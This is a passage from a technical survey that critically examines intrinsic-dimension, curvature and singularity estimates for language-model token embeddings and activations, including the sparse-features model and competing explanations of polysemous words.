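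Knees also become harder to see as k grows. For two planes, the slope doubles from 2 to 4 when the second one enters. For two sheets of dimension 64, it rises only from 64 to a peak of about 64.6, at a radius about five times δ. The rise is small and late because a slice through the edge of a high-dimensional ball contains a tiny share of its volume. Many sheets entering together have a larger effect. With 16,384 features, each face with 63 active features joins 16,321 sheets. If a nearby point lay on one of them and the other 16,320 were equally dense and equally distant, the slope would peak at about 79. Filling that many sheets evenly would take an enormous sample.

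### Curvature estimates from flat sheets

The crossing lines are straight, but the regression still assigns them a curvature. At radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, measured from the same point as before, the fitted dimension is 1.45 and the curvature is −6.5. At radii of 0.5, 1 and 2, the dimension is 1.49 and the curvature is +1.5. These figures omit a correction for bias in K, which changes neither sign. The first set of radii ends while the second line's contribution is still growing faster than the first line's, so the curve bends upward. The second set starts at the radius where the second line enters and covers the range where the slope falls back.

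A single entering sheet can therefore make the curvature estimate positive or negative. If sheets keep entering at increasing distances, the upward bend can continue across the whole fitted band, and the estimate will tend to be negative throughout. Robinson, Dey and Sweet found strongly negative curvature around the token embeddings of all three models they studied. Flat sheets could produce that result, but so could other arrangements.

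Straight-line distance also biases the curvature estimate. A circle has zero scalar curvature because measurements made along it cannot detect its bend. But the straight line between two points on a circle is shorter than the arc, so a ball defined by straight-line distance contains slightly more of the circle than one of the same radius defined by arc length. Robinson, Dey and Sweet calculate that this should produce an estimate of −0.75 for a circle of radius 1, and the median estimate was −1.29.

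*An Intrinsic Approach to Scalar-Curvature Estimation for Point Clouds* (Hickok and Blumberg, 2023) uses distances measured along the surface instead. It also estimates the density of points in each ball, because density that rises away from the centre adds points just as negative curvature does. The resulting estimate provably converges to the true curvature on a compact manifold as the sample grows, if the radii are chosen suitably. Neither correction would help with two crossing lines, which are not a manifold. With distances measured along the lines, the second line enters the ball at r = 1 instead of 0.5, and the slope still bends upward there, jumping from 1 to 2.

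### How much a growth curve can establish

Curry and colleagues found that the slope fell and then rose again for several vectors in their game-playing network. They take this as a sign that those vectors lie on "flares", lower-dimensional pieces that stick out of a higher-dimensional bulk. Noise around a union of equal-dimensional sheets would produce the same pattern. The slope would start high at the scale of the noise, fall towards k as the ball grew beyond that scale, and rise again as the ball reached other sheets.

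They also prove that any non-decreasing curve made of straight segments with whole-number slopes, and ending flat, is the growth curve of a point in some stratified space. The construction uses one half-disc per segment, with the dimension that the segment's slope requires, and glues the top of each half-disc to the centre of the next. A ball growing from the centre of the first half-disc fills it and then spreads into the second.

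With ordinary volume, the resulting segments are not quite straight. A new half-disc of two or more dimensions contributes almost nothing just after the ball reaches it, so the curve briefly levels off. A suitable density of points corrects this. But if the density can vary freely, a single straight line can also produce any of these curves, because the number of points within each radius can be chosen to match the curve.

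A growth curve around one point is weak evidence for strata, because almost any curve fits some stratified space if researchers can choose the space after seeing the curve. The sparse-features model is more restrictive. Its sheets are flat, their dimensions cannot exceed k, and they must cross where their active sets overlap. Testing these restrictions requires curves from many points and enough data to detect the sheets.

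### Why a sample rarely shows the sheets

A dictionary of n = 16,384 directions with k = 64 active at a time allows about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ active sets (these figures are illustrative, not measurements of any model). If all sets are equally likely, 50,000 samples, roughly the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, will almost certainly all lie on different sheets. A sample's neighbours then give no direct information about how far its own sheet extends.

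Even if all 50,000 samples lay on one 64-dimensional sheet, its dimension would be hard to measure. In 64 dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. If the samples covered the sheet evenly, a ball containing all of them would have a radius only 14 per cent larger than one containing the first ten, so the whole usable growth curve would fit into that narrow range. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that the number of points needed to explore a region properly grows exponentially with its dimension.

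An estimator's result for the isolated samples is easiest to calculate when every active feature has strength 1 and the feature directions are perpendicular. The possible activations are then separate points, so the true dimension is 0. Two samples that share j active features differ by 1 in each of 2(64 − j) coordinates, so their squared distance is 2(64 − j). The number of shared features averages 64²/16,384 = 0.25 and approximately follows a Poisson distribution. The other samples therefore lie at only a few distinct distances from any given sample.

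| Shared features, at least | Squared distance, at most | Expected number of samples | Slope up to the next shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 5.6 | 348 |
| 3 | 122 | 100 | 315 |
| 2 | 124 | 1,296 | 268 |
| 1 | 126 | 11,097 | 191 |
| 0 | 128 | 49,999 | |

From one shell to the next, the radius grows by less than 1 per cent while the count grows by a factor of 4 to 18. The slope over the nearest 11,000 samples is therefore between about 270 and 350, far from both the set's true dimension, 0, and the number of active features, 64.

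Methods that use only the closest neighbours do even worse. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) describes the two most common. The maximum-likelihood estimator takes the distance to a point's farthest chosen neighbour, divides it by the distance to each nearer one, and inverts the average logarithm of these ratios. TwoNN does the same with only the two nearest neighbours. As the ratios approach 1, the estimate grows without limit. In the example above, about three-quarters of the samples have two nearest neighbours at exactly the same distance, so the ratio is 1 and the local estimate is infinite.

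The 16,384 directions cannot all be perpendicular if the activations have only 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2. Suppose instead that they are random unit vectors, so that their inner products have a standard deviation of about 0.036. Two samples with no shared features differ by a signed sum of 128 directions, and the 8,128 inner products among those directions give the squared distance a standard deviation of about 6.5. The shells were only 2 apart in squared distance, so this interference makes them overlap. The distances then look almost the same as those in a Gaussian cloud that fills all 768 dimensions. A rough calculation gives a slope of 120 to 150 over the nearest thousand samples, although the set still consists of isolated points.

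That figure is also far below 768, which fits a known bias. Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator on manifolds of known dimension and found that both underestimated the dimension by more as it rose. So the same calculation can overstate the dimension of a set of isolated points and understate that of a full cloud.

Continuous feature strengths don't solve the problem. When feature directions are perpendicular and two samples share no features, the squared distance between them is the sum of their squared lengths. A given sample's neighbours of this kind are therefore ordered only by their lengths, shortest first. The growth curve then mostly reflects how a single number, the activation's length, varies across samples.

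Unequal use of features would help somewhat. The average number of features two samples share is the sum of the squared firing rates, so samples overlap more when some features are common. At the opposite extreme, in the four-dimensional example with ten planes, each plane would hold about 5,000 of 50,000 samples, and a local estimate away from the crossings would be close to 2.

### Estimated dimension and the number of active features

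Binnie and colleagues point out that a sufficiently winding curve can pass through any finite set of points, so dimension, like shape, is a property of the underlying set and not of the sample. For language models, even the underlying set's dimension may be uninformative. Schulte and Rügamer note that the embeddings of a finite vocabulary have an exact dimension of 0, and they extend the argument to the hidden activations of finite token sequences. A positive estimate therefore describes how distances between points are arranged over some range of scales.

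The same difficulty appeared earlier in research on binary data. *Intrinsic dimension estimation for discrete metrics* (2022) observes that most estimators assume continuously varying distances, but a discrete space has a smallest possible distance, so the usual limit of ever smaller balls has no clear meaning. Hanika and Hille (2024), in *What is the intrinsic dimension of your binary data?*, review one alternative, the correlation dimension. It is the slope of log C(r) against log r, where C(r) is the share of sample pairs within distance r of each other. The distance between two binary samples is the number of entries in which they differ. *What is the dimension of your binary data?* (2019) found that this slope tends to be very small and falls as independent data become sparser.

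The earlier example shows how such small values can arise. Suppose each of the 16,384 features is active independently with probability 1/256, so that 64 are active on average. Two samples then differ in about 127 features, with a standard deviation of about 11. Measured between the distances within which a quarter and three-quarters of all pairs fall, the slope is about 9 if distance is the number of differing features, or 18 if it is Euclidean. This slope grows with the square root of the number of active features, so quadrupling that number only doubles the estimate. The near-neighbour calculation, which fixed the number of active features at 64, gave about 300.

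The 2019 paper rescales these values to make them easier to interpret. Its normalised dimension is the number of independent columns, all with the same rate of ones, that would give the same slope as the data. For the independent features above, this is 16,384 by construction, which is the size of the dictionary. Calculating it requires the on/off features themselves, which can't be read directly from an activation.

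Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) provide a direct test on synthetic sparse sums in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They studied which geometric measurements predict when steering (adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour) works. For part of the study, they generated activations from dictionaries of known directions. The activations had 512 to 5,120 dimensions, the dictionaries had one, 10 or 100 times as many directions, and each activation contained 20, 40, 80 or 120 active background features. Another direction represented the property to be steered, and its average strength differed between two classes.

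Each of the 6,000 runs used 400 pairs of activations, each pair with one activation from each class, and applied TwoNN to the differences within the pairs. The estimated dimension had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the number of active background features, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. The runs also varied the number of dimensions, the size of the dictionary and the largest permitted overlap between directions, which may explain some of the scatter. A sample of 400 is also tiny for this purpose, since even the smallest configuration, with 512 directions and 20 active features, allows more than 10³⁵ active sets.

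## Tests on token embeddings

Token embeddings are the easiest language-model vectors to test, because they are the rows of a single matrix, one for each token, and nobody has to choose which texts to run through the model. However, the sample size is fixed, at 50,257 tokens for GPT-2. Robinson, Dey and Sweet used growth curves to estimate dimension and curvature from such matrices in 2024, and Robinson and colleagues developed the curves into a statistical test in 2025. Their results are weaker evidence of singular geometry than later papers have assumed, and they have little bearing on the sparse-features model.

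### Dimension and curvature in three models

Robinson, Dey and Sweet studied the token embeddings of three models. GPT-2's embeddings have 768 dimensions, while those of Mistral7B and Llemma7B, a model for mathematics, have 4,096. They treated numeric tokens, those that contain a digit, as a separate group.

| Model | Group | Tokens | Median dimension | Median curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Non-numeric | 48,563 | 498 | −63 |
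| GPT-2 | Numeric | 1,694 | 15.8 | −2.4 |
| Llemma7B | Non-numeric | 31,972 | 10.5 | −169 |
| Llemma7B | Numeric | 44 | 6.8 | −170 |
| Mistral7B | Non-numeric | 31,985 | 5.6 | −5,036 |
| Mistral7B | Numeric | 31 | 2.8 | −5,693 |

They concluded that the embeddings of all three models form a stratified manifold with negatively curved strata. They inferred the strata from knees in individual growth curves and from abrupt changes of dimension across a two-dimensional plot of the tokens. The plot is weak evidence because it was made with t-SNE, which places similar vectors near each other but only assigns positions to the points it receives. It defines no function on the space between those points, which undermines their argument that t-SNE is continuous and therefore keeps connected regions connected.

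The dimensions in GPT-2 do vary with the type of token. A poster by Robinson and colleagues describes three peaks in a later version of the histogram. Numbers, months, days of the week and compass directions have the lowest dimensions, word fragments have the highest, and single English words are in between.

If feature strengths vary freely, the dimension can truly vary between tokens only if some tokens have more active features than others. This is plausible, since a number may need fewer features than an ordinary word. But 498 active features in 768 dimensions would not be sparse, and 498 also exceeds 384, the largest k for which an activation can always determine its active set. The slope need not equal k, though. In the earlier example, sums of 64 random directions in 768 dimensions gave slopes of 120 to 150. So the GPT-2 estimate counts against the model only if it measures the dimension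 of a single sheet.

The curvature estimates have the same limitation. A flat sheet has zero curvature, so a reliably negative value inside one sheet would contradict the model. But these estimates come from much larger balls. The fits start at the 10th nearest token in GPT-2, the 100th in Llemma7B and the 150th in Mistral7B, and flat sheets entering balls of that size can bend the growth curve upward, as negative curvature does.

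The curvatures also can't be compared across models without adjusting for scale. Halving the length of every embedding leaves the shape unchanged but quadruples its curvature. Mistral7B's median curvature is 30 times Llemma7B's, but shrinking the same shape to about a fifth of its size would produce the same ratio.

### Testing for a change of slope

The 2025 NeurIPS study by Robinson and colleagues added a fourth model, Pythia6.9B. It also replaced judgments by eye with tests of null hypotheses against tokens' growth curves.

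The fibre-bundle hypothesis, unlike the manifold hypothesis, allows the slope to fall as the radius grows. In a long, narrow strip, for example, the area within radius r of a point grows as r² when r is small, but roughly in proportion to r once the radius extends past both sides. The long direction is called the base and the short one the fibre.

More generally, the hypothesis assumes a smooth map p from the token space T onto a manifold S, the base. The matrix of derivatives of p must have rank dim S at every point, which gives all the fibres the same dimension. Theorem 1 of the study then describes the volume v(r) within distance r of a token:

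- up to some radius ρ, v(r) is of order r^(dim T);
- beyond ρ, v(r) is v(ρ) plus a term of order (r − ρ)^(dim S).

Robinson and colleagues read this as a slope that can only decrease with radius. They rejected the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changed with a p-value below 10⁻³. If the change was an increase, they also rejected the fibre-bundle hypothesis, which they tested separately at smaller and larger radii. They illustrated the method with three GPT-2 tokens. The curve for "#" had a steady slope of about 53, the one for "¢" flattened at a radius of about 3.9, and the one for "$" changed slope at 3.8 and steepened at 4.0. None of these changes reached the 10⁻³ threshold.

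The theorem is less strict than the test because its second part gives only an upper limit on the volume, which doesn't rule out a brief steepening. A sudden change in token density could also cause a rejection without any singularity.

Every rejection also depends on the reach, the largest distance within which each point of the surrounding space has a single nearest point on the set. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally close to every point of the circle. If two layers of a folded sheet are 0.2 apart, the reach is at most 0.1. A ball with a radius below the reach cannot touch a second layer, so only slope changes at such radii count against a manifold. Robinson and colleagues chose the reach by inspecting the growth curves of a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than the one they chose, a strongly curved manifold could produce the same slope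 changes. A rejection therefore doesn't establish a singularity, although they write in one place that it does.

A union of crossing sheets has zero reach, so with unlimited data the sparse-features model would violate the manifold hypothesis at any radius.

### How many rejections chance would produce

A test with a threshold of 10⁻³ rejects the null hypothesis for about one token in a thousand even if the hypothesis is true for every token. The table compares the reported rejections with that rate, assuming one test per token.

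| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Expected by chance | Fibre-bundle rejections, smaller radii | Fibre-bundle rejections, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Robinson and colleagues say their smallest reported p-values account for multiple testing, but they don't describe a correction for the size of the vocabulary. Their lists of individual tokens look uncorrected. Across the four models, 147 entries have p-values between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, close to the 148 expected by chance.

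The excess is in the smallest p-values. There are 48 below 10⁻⁴, compared with 16 expected by chance, and 18 below 10⁻⁵, compared with fewer than two expected. "Laughable" and "Thankfully" each appear twice in the GPT-2 list, so the method may have tested two slope changes per token. That would at most double the numbers expected by chance, which would still leave an excess below 10⁻⁵.

The standard Bonferroni correction, which divides an overall error rate of 5 per cent by the number of tokens, would leave seven rejections: "Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2, three tokens in Llemma7B, "CV" in Mistral7B and "psychotic" in Pythia6.9B. One rejected token is enough to reject the hypothesis for a whole model, so the main conclusion could still hold, but only if p-values of about one in a million are accurate. Each point on a growth curve includes all the tokens counted at smaller radii, so the errors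 along the curve are correlated. A regression that treats them as independent gives p-values that are too small.

Most of the listed tokens could therefore be false alarms, which makes the patterns reported among them hard to interpret. For example, Llemma7B and Mistral7B have the same tokens but different lists of irregular ones. Robinson and colleagues take this difference as a sign that training leaves a distinctive mark on each model, but two lists made up mostly of false alarms would also differ.

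### Slope increases and the power of the test

The sparse-features model predicts that the slope increases when more sheets enter the ball. Only 23 of the 195 entries are increases. Robinson and colleagues describe increases as more frequent at larger radii. This is true for Llemma7B and Mistral7B, but overall 13 are at smaller radii and 10 at larger ones. If false alarms were equally often increases and decreases, chance alone would produce about 80 increases.

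Detecting few increases would count against the model only if the test were able to find them. At best, a slope of m estimated from N neighbours has a standard error of about m/√N. In the earlier calculation for sheets of dimension 64, a single entering sheet raised the slope to about 64.6. The test would need about 250,000 neighbours on each side of the change, or five times GPT-2's vocabulary, to have an even chance of detecting that rise at the 10⁻³ level. When 16,320 sheets entered together, the slope peaked at about 79. Detecting that would take about 500 neighbours on each side, but they would have to lie on the right sheets, and with realistic numbers of features almost no two tokens share a sheet.

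A vocabulary of random 64-feature sums would look much like a sample from a smooth Gaussian cloud, as the earlier distance calculation suggested. The test should then reject at close to the chance rate, even though the underlying set is singular. The rarity of slope increases is therefore compatible with both the sparse-features model and a smooth cloud.

### Short embeddings and inflated dimensions

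The 2025 study found much lower dimensions at larger radii. The median fell from 389 at smaller radii to 14 at larger ones in GPT-2, from 48 to 6 in Mistral7B, from 108 to 5 in Pythia6.9B, and from 4,096 to 11 in Llemma7B. The lower quartile for Llemma7B at smaller radii was also 4,096, the full number of dimensions available. Taken literally, this would mean that its embeddings fill the whole space around most tokens, which would contradict any model with sparse active sets.

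In the 2024 study, Robinson, Dey and Sweet noticed that, for the Llemma7B tokens they examined, the nearest 100 or so tokens were all at the same distance. They suspected rounding and left those neighbours out, which gave the median of 10.5. When many neighbours are at the same distance, the growth curve is vertical and its slope has no finite value, so the 4,096 is probably a ceiling imposed by the software or the method rather than a measurement.

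*A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) traces high estimates in other models to a group of unusually short embeddings. Suppose embeddings point in nearly perpendicular directions and most have length 1. Two embeddings of length 1 are then about 1.41 apart, but each is only 1.00 to 1.02 from any embedding shorter than 0.2. The short embeddings therefore become the nearest neighbours of all the others, at almost the same distance. If the number of neighbours rises from 10 to 500 between distances 1.00 and 1.02, the log-log slope is about 200, whatever the shape of the other embeddings.

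To test this, Quemy reran Robinson and colleagues' released code on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, with and without the shortest tenth of the embeddings. At smaller radii, removing the shortest embeddings lowered the median dimension from 507 to 41, and the share of tokens with a dimension above 300 from 82 per cent to zero. At larger radii, the median rose only from 46 to 57. The test rejected the manifold hypothesis at three tokens before the removal and two after. Quemy treats these rejections as genuine but unexplained, although chance would produce about four.

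With a different estimator, removing the short embeddings lowered the median dimension from 52 to 24. The estimate fell for 93.5 per cent of the remaining tokens, so the drop was not simply a result of deleting high-dimensional tokens. The short embeddings had a median dimension of only 14. Rescaling every embedding to length 1, without removing any, also gave a median of 24. The effect explains an earlier result of Kataiwa and colleagues, in which the dimension of Pythia's embeddings grew from 27 to 122 as the models got larger. Quemy reproduced those figures, but without the short embeddings the estimates were between about 10 and 17 at every size.

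This removes the main difficulty GPT-2 posed for the sparse-features model. An estimate of 24 or 41 is compatible with sparse active sets in 768 dimensions, although it doesn't show how many features are active. The short embeddings may also explain part of the gap between numeric and non-numeric tokens. Robinson, Dey and Sweet found that GPT-2's numeric tokens lie close together, so their nearest neighbours are probably other numbers, while the nearest neighbours of ordinary words are more likely to be the short embeddings. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with the short embeddings removed.

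Some variation in dimension may be real. After removing the short embeddings, Quemy found that the typical dimension estimate for a region of a model's vocabulary was within about 10 per cent of the estimate for the whole vocabulary. But these regions contained up to 800 tokens, large enough to hide differences between small clusters. Lee et al. (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, measured the dimension around individual tokens and found that it varied, with low-dimensional tokens often in clusters of related meaning. They also found that a token's local geometry was similar across models, which is better evidence of structure than a small p-value in one model.

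A group of very short or nearly identical embeddings might also explain the "isolated" tokens. Robinson, Dey and Sweet report that nearly half of the numeric tokens in Llemma7B and Mistral7B have a local dimension of about 0, from which they infer that these tokens are far from all others. The sparse-features model allows isolated points, for instance if features switch on at a fixed strength, but doesn't predict them.

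However, a token far from all others should have a steep growth curve, because most of the vocabulary is at a similar distance from it. In a fit that starts at the 100th or 150th neighbour, a slope near zero instead suggests that the token is in a tight clump far from all other tokens. A clump of 100 to 150 tokens would also look equidistant from outside, as the 2024 study found. Quemy did not test these two models but found a similar clump in GLM-4.7, a Chinese open model, where 485 near-zero embeddings share one direction.

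### Possible cusps

Flat sheets cannot form cusps, so a confirmed cusp would contradict the sparse-features model more directly than any dimension estimate. Robinson and colleagues report two possible cusps in Mistral7B, at the tokens "ember" and "P". They also mark ":" and "ly" as possible pinch points, like those between the sausages in a chain. They identified all four by eye in a three-dimensional plot of the 4,096-dimensional embeddings, made with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Of the four tokens, only "ember" appears in their list of rejections.

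They describe a cusp as a sharp exposed point, but this also describes the corner of a flat wedge, and non-negative feature strengths produce many such corners. In a true cusp, the two edges leave the tip in the same direction. PCA would not hide this difference in a complete shape, because a linear projection of a flat piece is also flat. But with a few hundred scattered tokens, a group that merely thins out towards one end can look like a cusp.

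A growth curve centred on the tip could distinguish a wedge's corner from a cusp if enough tokens lay close to the tip, but no such measurement exists for "ember". The area within distance r of a wedge's corner grows as r². For the region between the curves y = x^(3/2) and y = −x^(3/2), which meet in a cusp, the area within distance r of the cusp grows as r^2.5.

### From embeddings to prompts and outputs

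Robinson and colleagues also argue that context cannot permanently remove the singularities. A prompt of w tokens corresponds to a point in Tʷ, the space of all lists of w embeddings. Their lemma is that if X and X × Y are both manifolds, then Y is a manifold too. It would follow that if T is singular, then for every w, at least one of Tʷ and Tʷ⁺¹ is also singular.

The lemma is false in general. In the 1950s, R. H. Bing constructed a space that is not a manifold but whose product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. The lemma's conclusion still holds for a union of sheets. If one position of the prompt holds an embedding where three or more half-sheets meet, and the other positions hold embeddings from the middle of a sheet, then the space of nearby prompts is the same book-like crossing with extra flat dimensions, so it is singular at every prompt length. This argument applies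 only to lists of separate embeddings, before the network's layers combine them.

Theorem 2 of the study concerns the model's output. Let b be the dimension of a manifold that contains all the token embeddings, d the dimension of the embedding space, and m the number of output tokens collected. If

2wb/d < m ≤ w,

then for a generic transformer, meaning all but exceptional ones, the map from prompts to outputs preserves the shape of Tʷ, including its singular points. With the median dimensions at larger radii as b, all four models satisfy the condition. With those at smaller radii, GPT-2 would need 1,038 output tokens, more than its 1,024-token context allows, and Llemma7B fails too.

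The median is the wrong number because the manifold must contain every embedding, not just half of them. The theorem does not apply to a sparse-features model that allows all combinations of features. At an activation with k − 1 active features, the lines added by the inactive features normally span the whole space. A smooth manifold containing all these lines must have b = d, and the condition then requires both m > 2w and m ≤ w, which is impossible.

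Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't imply that small changes to a prompt cause large changes in the response, because a map can preserve a singular point and still change gradually around it. Robinson and colleagues suggest that irregular tokens make responses unstable, but leave experiments on responses for future work. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* reports as established that the network's layers preserve the types of singularity and that the singular points correspond to words with several meanings. In Robinson and colleagues' study, the first claim depends on the conditions above, and the second is only a proposed explanation.

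### Can a vocabulary be a sample?

A p-value is the probability that a random sample from a regular space would produce a slope change at least as large as the one observed. A vocabulary is not a random sample, because the tokenizer fixes the list of tokens before training, and training then gives each token a position.

A smooth surface and a union of sheets can both pass through the same finite set of points, so measuring distances more precisely would not distinguish them. Choosing between them requires another criterion, such as how simply each shape describes the points or whether it recurs in other models.

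Later papers have mostly responded by weakening the manifold assumption or applying it elsewhere in the model. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) treats token embeddings as samples from distributions on local manifolds. It first allows each neighbourhood of related meanings to contain a small union of manifolds, which could cross. It then assumes that a single smooth manifold approximates the data in every small enough neighbourhood, which rules out crossings. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for token embeddings but places the manifold in the later layers, where activations also depend on context.

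### A game-playing transformer

The finite vocabulary matters less for a network that takes images as input. Curry and colleagues studied one such network, a small transformer that collects two coins in a game while avoiding moving spotlights. Each observation was an 84 × 84 colour image from one of 250 games. The local dimensions fell into four groups: 6 to 8, 9 to 10, 11 to 13, and 14 to 21.

Observations with low dimensions tended to come from the start of a game, when few spotlights were present, while those with high dimensions usually contained many spotlights. In the two games that Curry and colleagues followed step by step, the dimension also rose around the times when the player collected a coin or seemed to have several options.

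The sparse-features model would easily explain the rise in estimated dimension if each spotlight activated additional features, since more active features mean a higher-dimensional subspace. But a smooth representation of the spotlights' positions would also gain dimensions with each new spotlight. Researchers could train an SAE on these vectors to check whether the number of active features rises with the estimated dimension.

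The evidence for singular points is weaker in the game than in the language models. Curry and colleagues plotted curves for eight observations, and in four of them the slope fell and then rose again. They judged these changes by eye and did not calculate p-values. The observations are also not independent, because consecutive images from one game are nearly the same. As a ball around one observation grows, it may first take in images from the same game and then images from other games, which could make the curve steepen even if the underlying space were smooth.

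## Words with several meanings: glued points or sums of senses

A static embedding gives each word one vector, however many meanings the word has. The vector for "mole" should be close to both "birthmark" and "counterspy", but those two should be far from each other. Jakubowski and colleagues conclude that "mole" is a singular point where distant regions of meaning touch, and Robinson and colleagues later suggest the same explanation for their irregular tokens. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the vector as a weighted sum of the vectors that the word's senses would have had separately. In that account, ambiguity creates no singular point, and words with a single meaning are more likely to be singular.

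### Gluing meanings together

Jakubowski and colleagues assume that a hypothetical space of meanings is a manifold. If every meaning had its own word, the word vectors would form a space of the same shape. Real languages reuse words, so several distant points in the meaning space map to one vector. A manifold with finitely many points glued together like this is called a pinched manifold. Synonyms don't affect the argument, because having two words for one point leaves the shape unchanged.

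The punctured neighbourhood of a vector is the space around it, without the vector itself. If the space has at least two dimensions, the punctured neighbourhood of the vector for a word with m meanings should split into m pieces, as with glued points on a doughnut.

A vocabulary is too sparse to show these pieces directly, so Jakubowski and colleagues estimate them with a topological polysemy score:

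1. Rescale all word vectors to length 1.
2. Take the n words nearest to the target word, leaving out the target itself.
3. Draw an arrow from the target to each of these words, and rescale the arrows to length 1 so that only their directions matter.
4. Grow a ball around the tip of each arrow, and record the distance at which each group of tips merges with another.
5. Compute the Wasserstein norm of this record, which here is half the sum of the merge distances.

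They trained their vectors on the 65 million words supplied for a task in SemEval-2010, a language-processing competition. Entrants had to group 8,915 uses of 100 ambiguous words by meaning, and human annotators provided the correct groups. The table shows how the score correlates with the number of those groups, the number of meanings in the electronic dictionary WordNet, and word frequency.

| Neighbours (n) | SemEval meanings (100 words) | WordNet meanings (62,049 words) | Frequency (127,151 words) |
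|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.001 | 0.122 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.424 | 0.085 | −0.006 |
| 100 | 0.333 | 0.055 | −0.013 |

A correlation of 0.424 accounts for 18 per cent of the variation among the 100 words, while 0.085 accounts for less than 1 per cent. Jakubowski and colleagues attribute the weak WordNet result to their small corpus and to WordNet's very fine distinctions between meanings. They also argue that ten neighbours are too few to capture several meanings, but that number gave the highest correlation with WordNet.

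Common words tend to have more meanings, so word frequency could produce a correlation without any gluing. The last column seems to rule this out for the vocabulary as a whole, but frequency could still be related to the score among the 100 SemEval words, the only ones with a sizeable correlation.

The score is also not a count of pieces. "Sniff", with three SemEval meanings, scored 27.3, and "house", with 14, scored 29.0. Fifty neighbours merge 49 times, so these scores correspond to average merge distances of about 1.11 and 1.18, or arrows 67 and 72 degrees apart. If the neighbours of "house" formed 14 tight groups, most merges would be much shorter than that. Increasing every merge distance for "sniff" by 6 per cent would raise its score to about that of "house" without adding any pieces.

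Rawson, Dooley and colleagues tried to count the pieces directly in *Topological Data Analysis for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2022), keeping only groups that stayed separate for unusually long. For words with 10 to 19 meanings, their best estimates were wrong by 19 per cent on average. Guessing 13 every time would be wrong by about 18 per cent if the true numbers were evenly spread over that range, so the method did no better than a fixed guess. The best neighbourhood size was 200 words for this group but 25 for words with two to nine meanings, so choosing the size requires some idea of how many meanings a word has.

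For the SemEval task, Jakubowski and colleagues used a simpler method. They clustered each word's neighbours and assigned each use of the word to the cluster that shared the most words with the surrounding text. Their best version had a V-measure of 0.175 and an F-score of 0.420, two standard measures of agreement with the human groups, and ranked second among the methods they compared by the product of the two. But it used 5,000 neighbours, about 4 per cent of the vocabulary, which is far too many to test the shape immediately around a word. Newer methods also score much higher. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, obtained 0.436 and 0.675 on the same task with PolyLM, a model that learns a separate vector for each sense.

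### Adding senses together

Arora and colleagues begin with a thought experiment. Suppose someone marked every "tie" in a corpus as either the clothing or the drawn match, and then trained a separate vector for each. If the two senses occur f₁ and f₂ times, the ordinary vector should be approximately

v(tie) ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) · v(tie₁) + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) · v(tie₂).

They derive this from a model of text in which each passage has a topic vector, and words whose vectors point in a similar direction are more likely to appear. The model implies that a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average of its contexts. "Tie" appears in both clothing and sport contexts, so its average context is a weighted average of the two. When they fitted the transformation on two-thirds of the words and tested it on the rest, the predicted vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the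 real ones. Without the transformation, the similarity was about 0.58.

A vector can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, so the formula alone doesn't determine the senses. Arora and colleagues address this by decomposing all the words together. The clothing sense of "tie" should point in roughly the same direction as "shoe" and "jacket", so a limited set of shared directions should be enough for the whole vocabulary. They call these directions discourse atoms. Using sparse coding, they found about 2,000 atoms in 300 dimensions such that each word's vector is approximately a sum of at most five. This is the sparse-features model applied to words, with n = 2,000, d = 300 and k = 5. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite this result as evidence of superposition.

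For "tie", the five atoms lie near words for clothing (trousers, blouse), league seasons (teams, winning), match results (scoreline, goalless), wiring (cables, electrical) and opera singers (soprano, baritone). The opera atom is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say such mistakes are common in the final atom or two. They allow every word five atoms regardless of how many meanings it has, so the number of atoms doesn't measure ambiguity. Runs from different random starting points found largely the same atoms, and most strengths were positive although the method allowed negative ones, which suggests that the atoms reflect real structure.

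To test whether the atoms capture senses, they gave the program a word and 20 candidate senses, each described by eight related words, and it had to select the true ones. When it chose four, 65 per cent of its choices were correct, and it found 75 per cent of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native English speakers performed similarly. But the program compared each candidate with the word's own vector as well as its atoms, so the atoms alone don't account for the result.

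They also checked whether a word's vector lies close to the span of its sense vectors, which they built from WordNet's definitions and example sentences. The average cosine between a word and this span was 0.72 to 0.76, compared with about 0.1 between a random vector and the span of three senses. A random vector is a weak comparison because the vector for a single sense might already lie close to the word's vector.

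### Opposite predictions about singular points

Jakubowski and colleagues cite Arora's result as a sign that the word space may have as few as five dimensions. But a union of five-dimensional sheets is singular where the sheets meet, even if no points are glued together.

The two accounts place the singular points at different words. For the sum-of-senses account, suppose each sense is one feature, any k features can combine, and strengths are non-negative. A word with one meaning has one active feature and lies where many sheets meet, so it is singular. A word with k meanings has k active features and lies inside a single sheet, where the union is flat. In the glued account, the word with one meaning is regular and the ambiguous word is singular.

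They also differ on the pieces. Rescaling vectors to length 1 removes one dimension, so the points near a one-feature vector differ from it only by small amounts of up to k − 1 other features. If k = 2, only one other feature can be present. Switching from one added feature to another then means passing through the original vector, so with 2,000 features the punctured neighbourhood has 1,999 pieces, whatever the word means.

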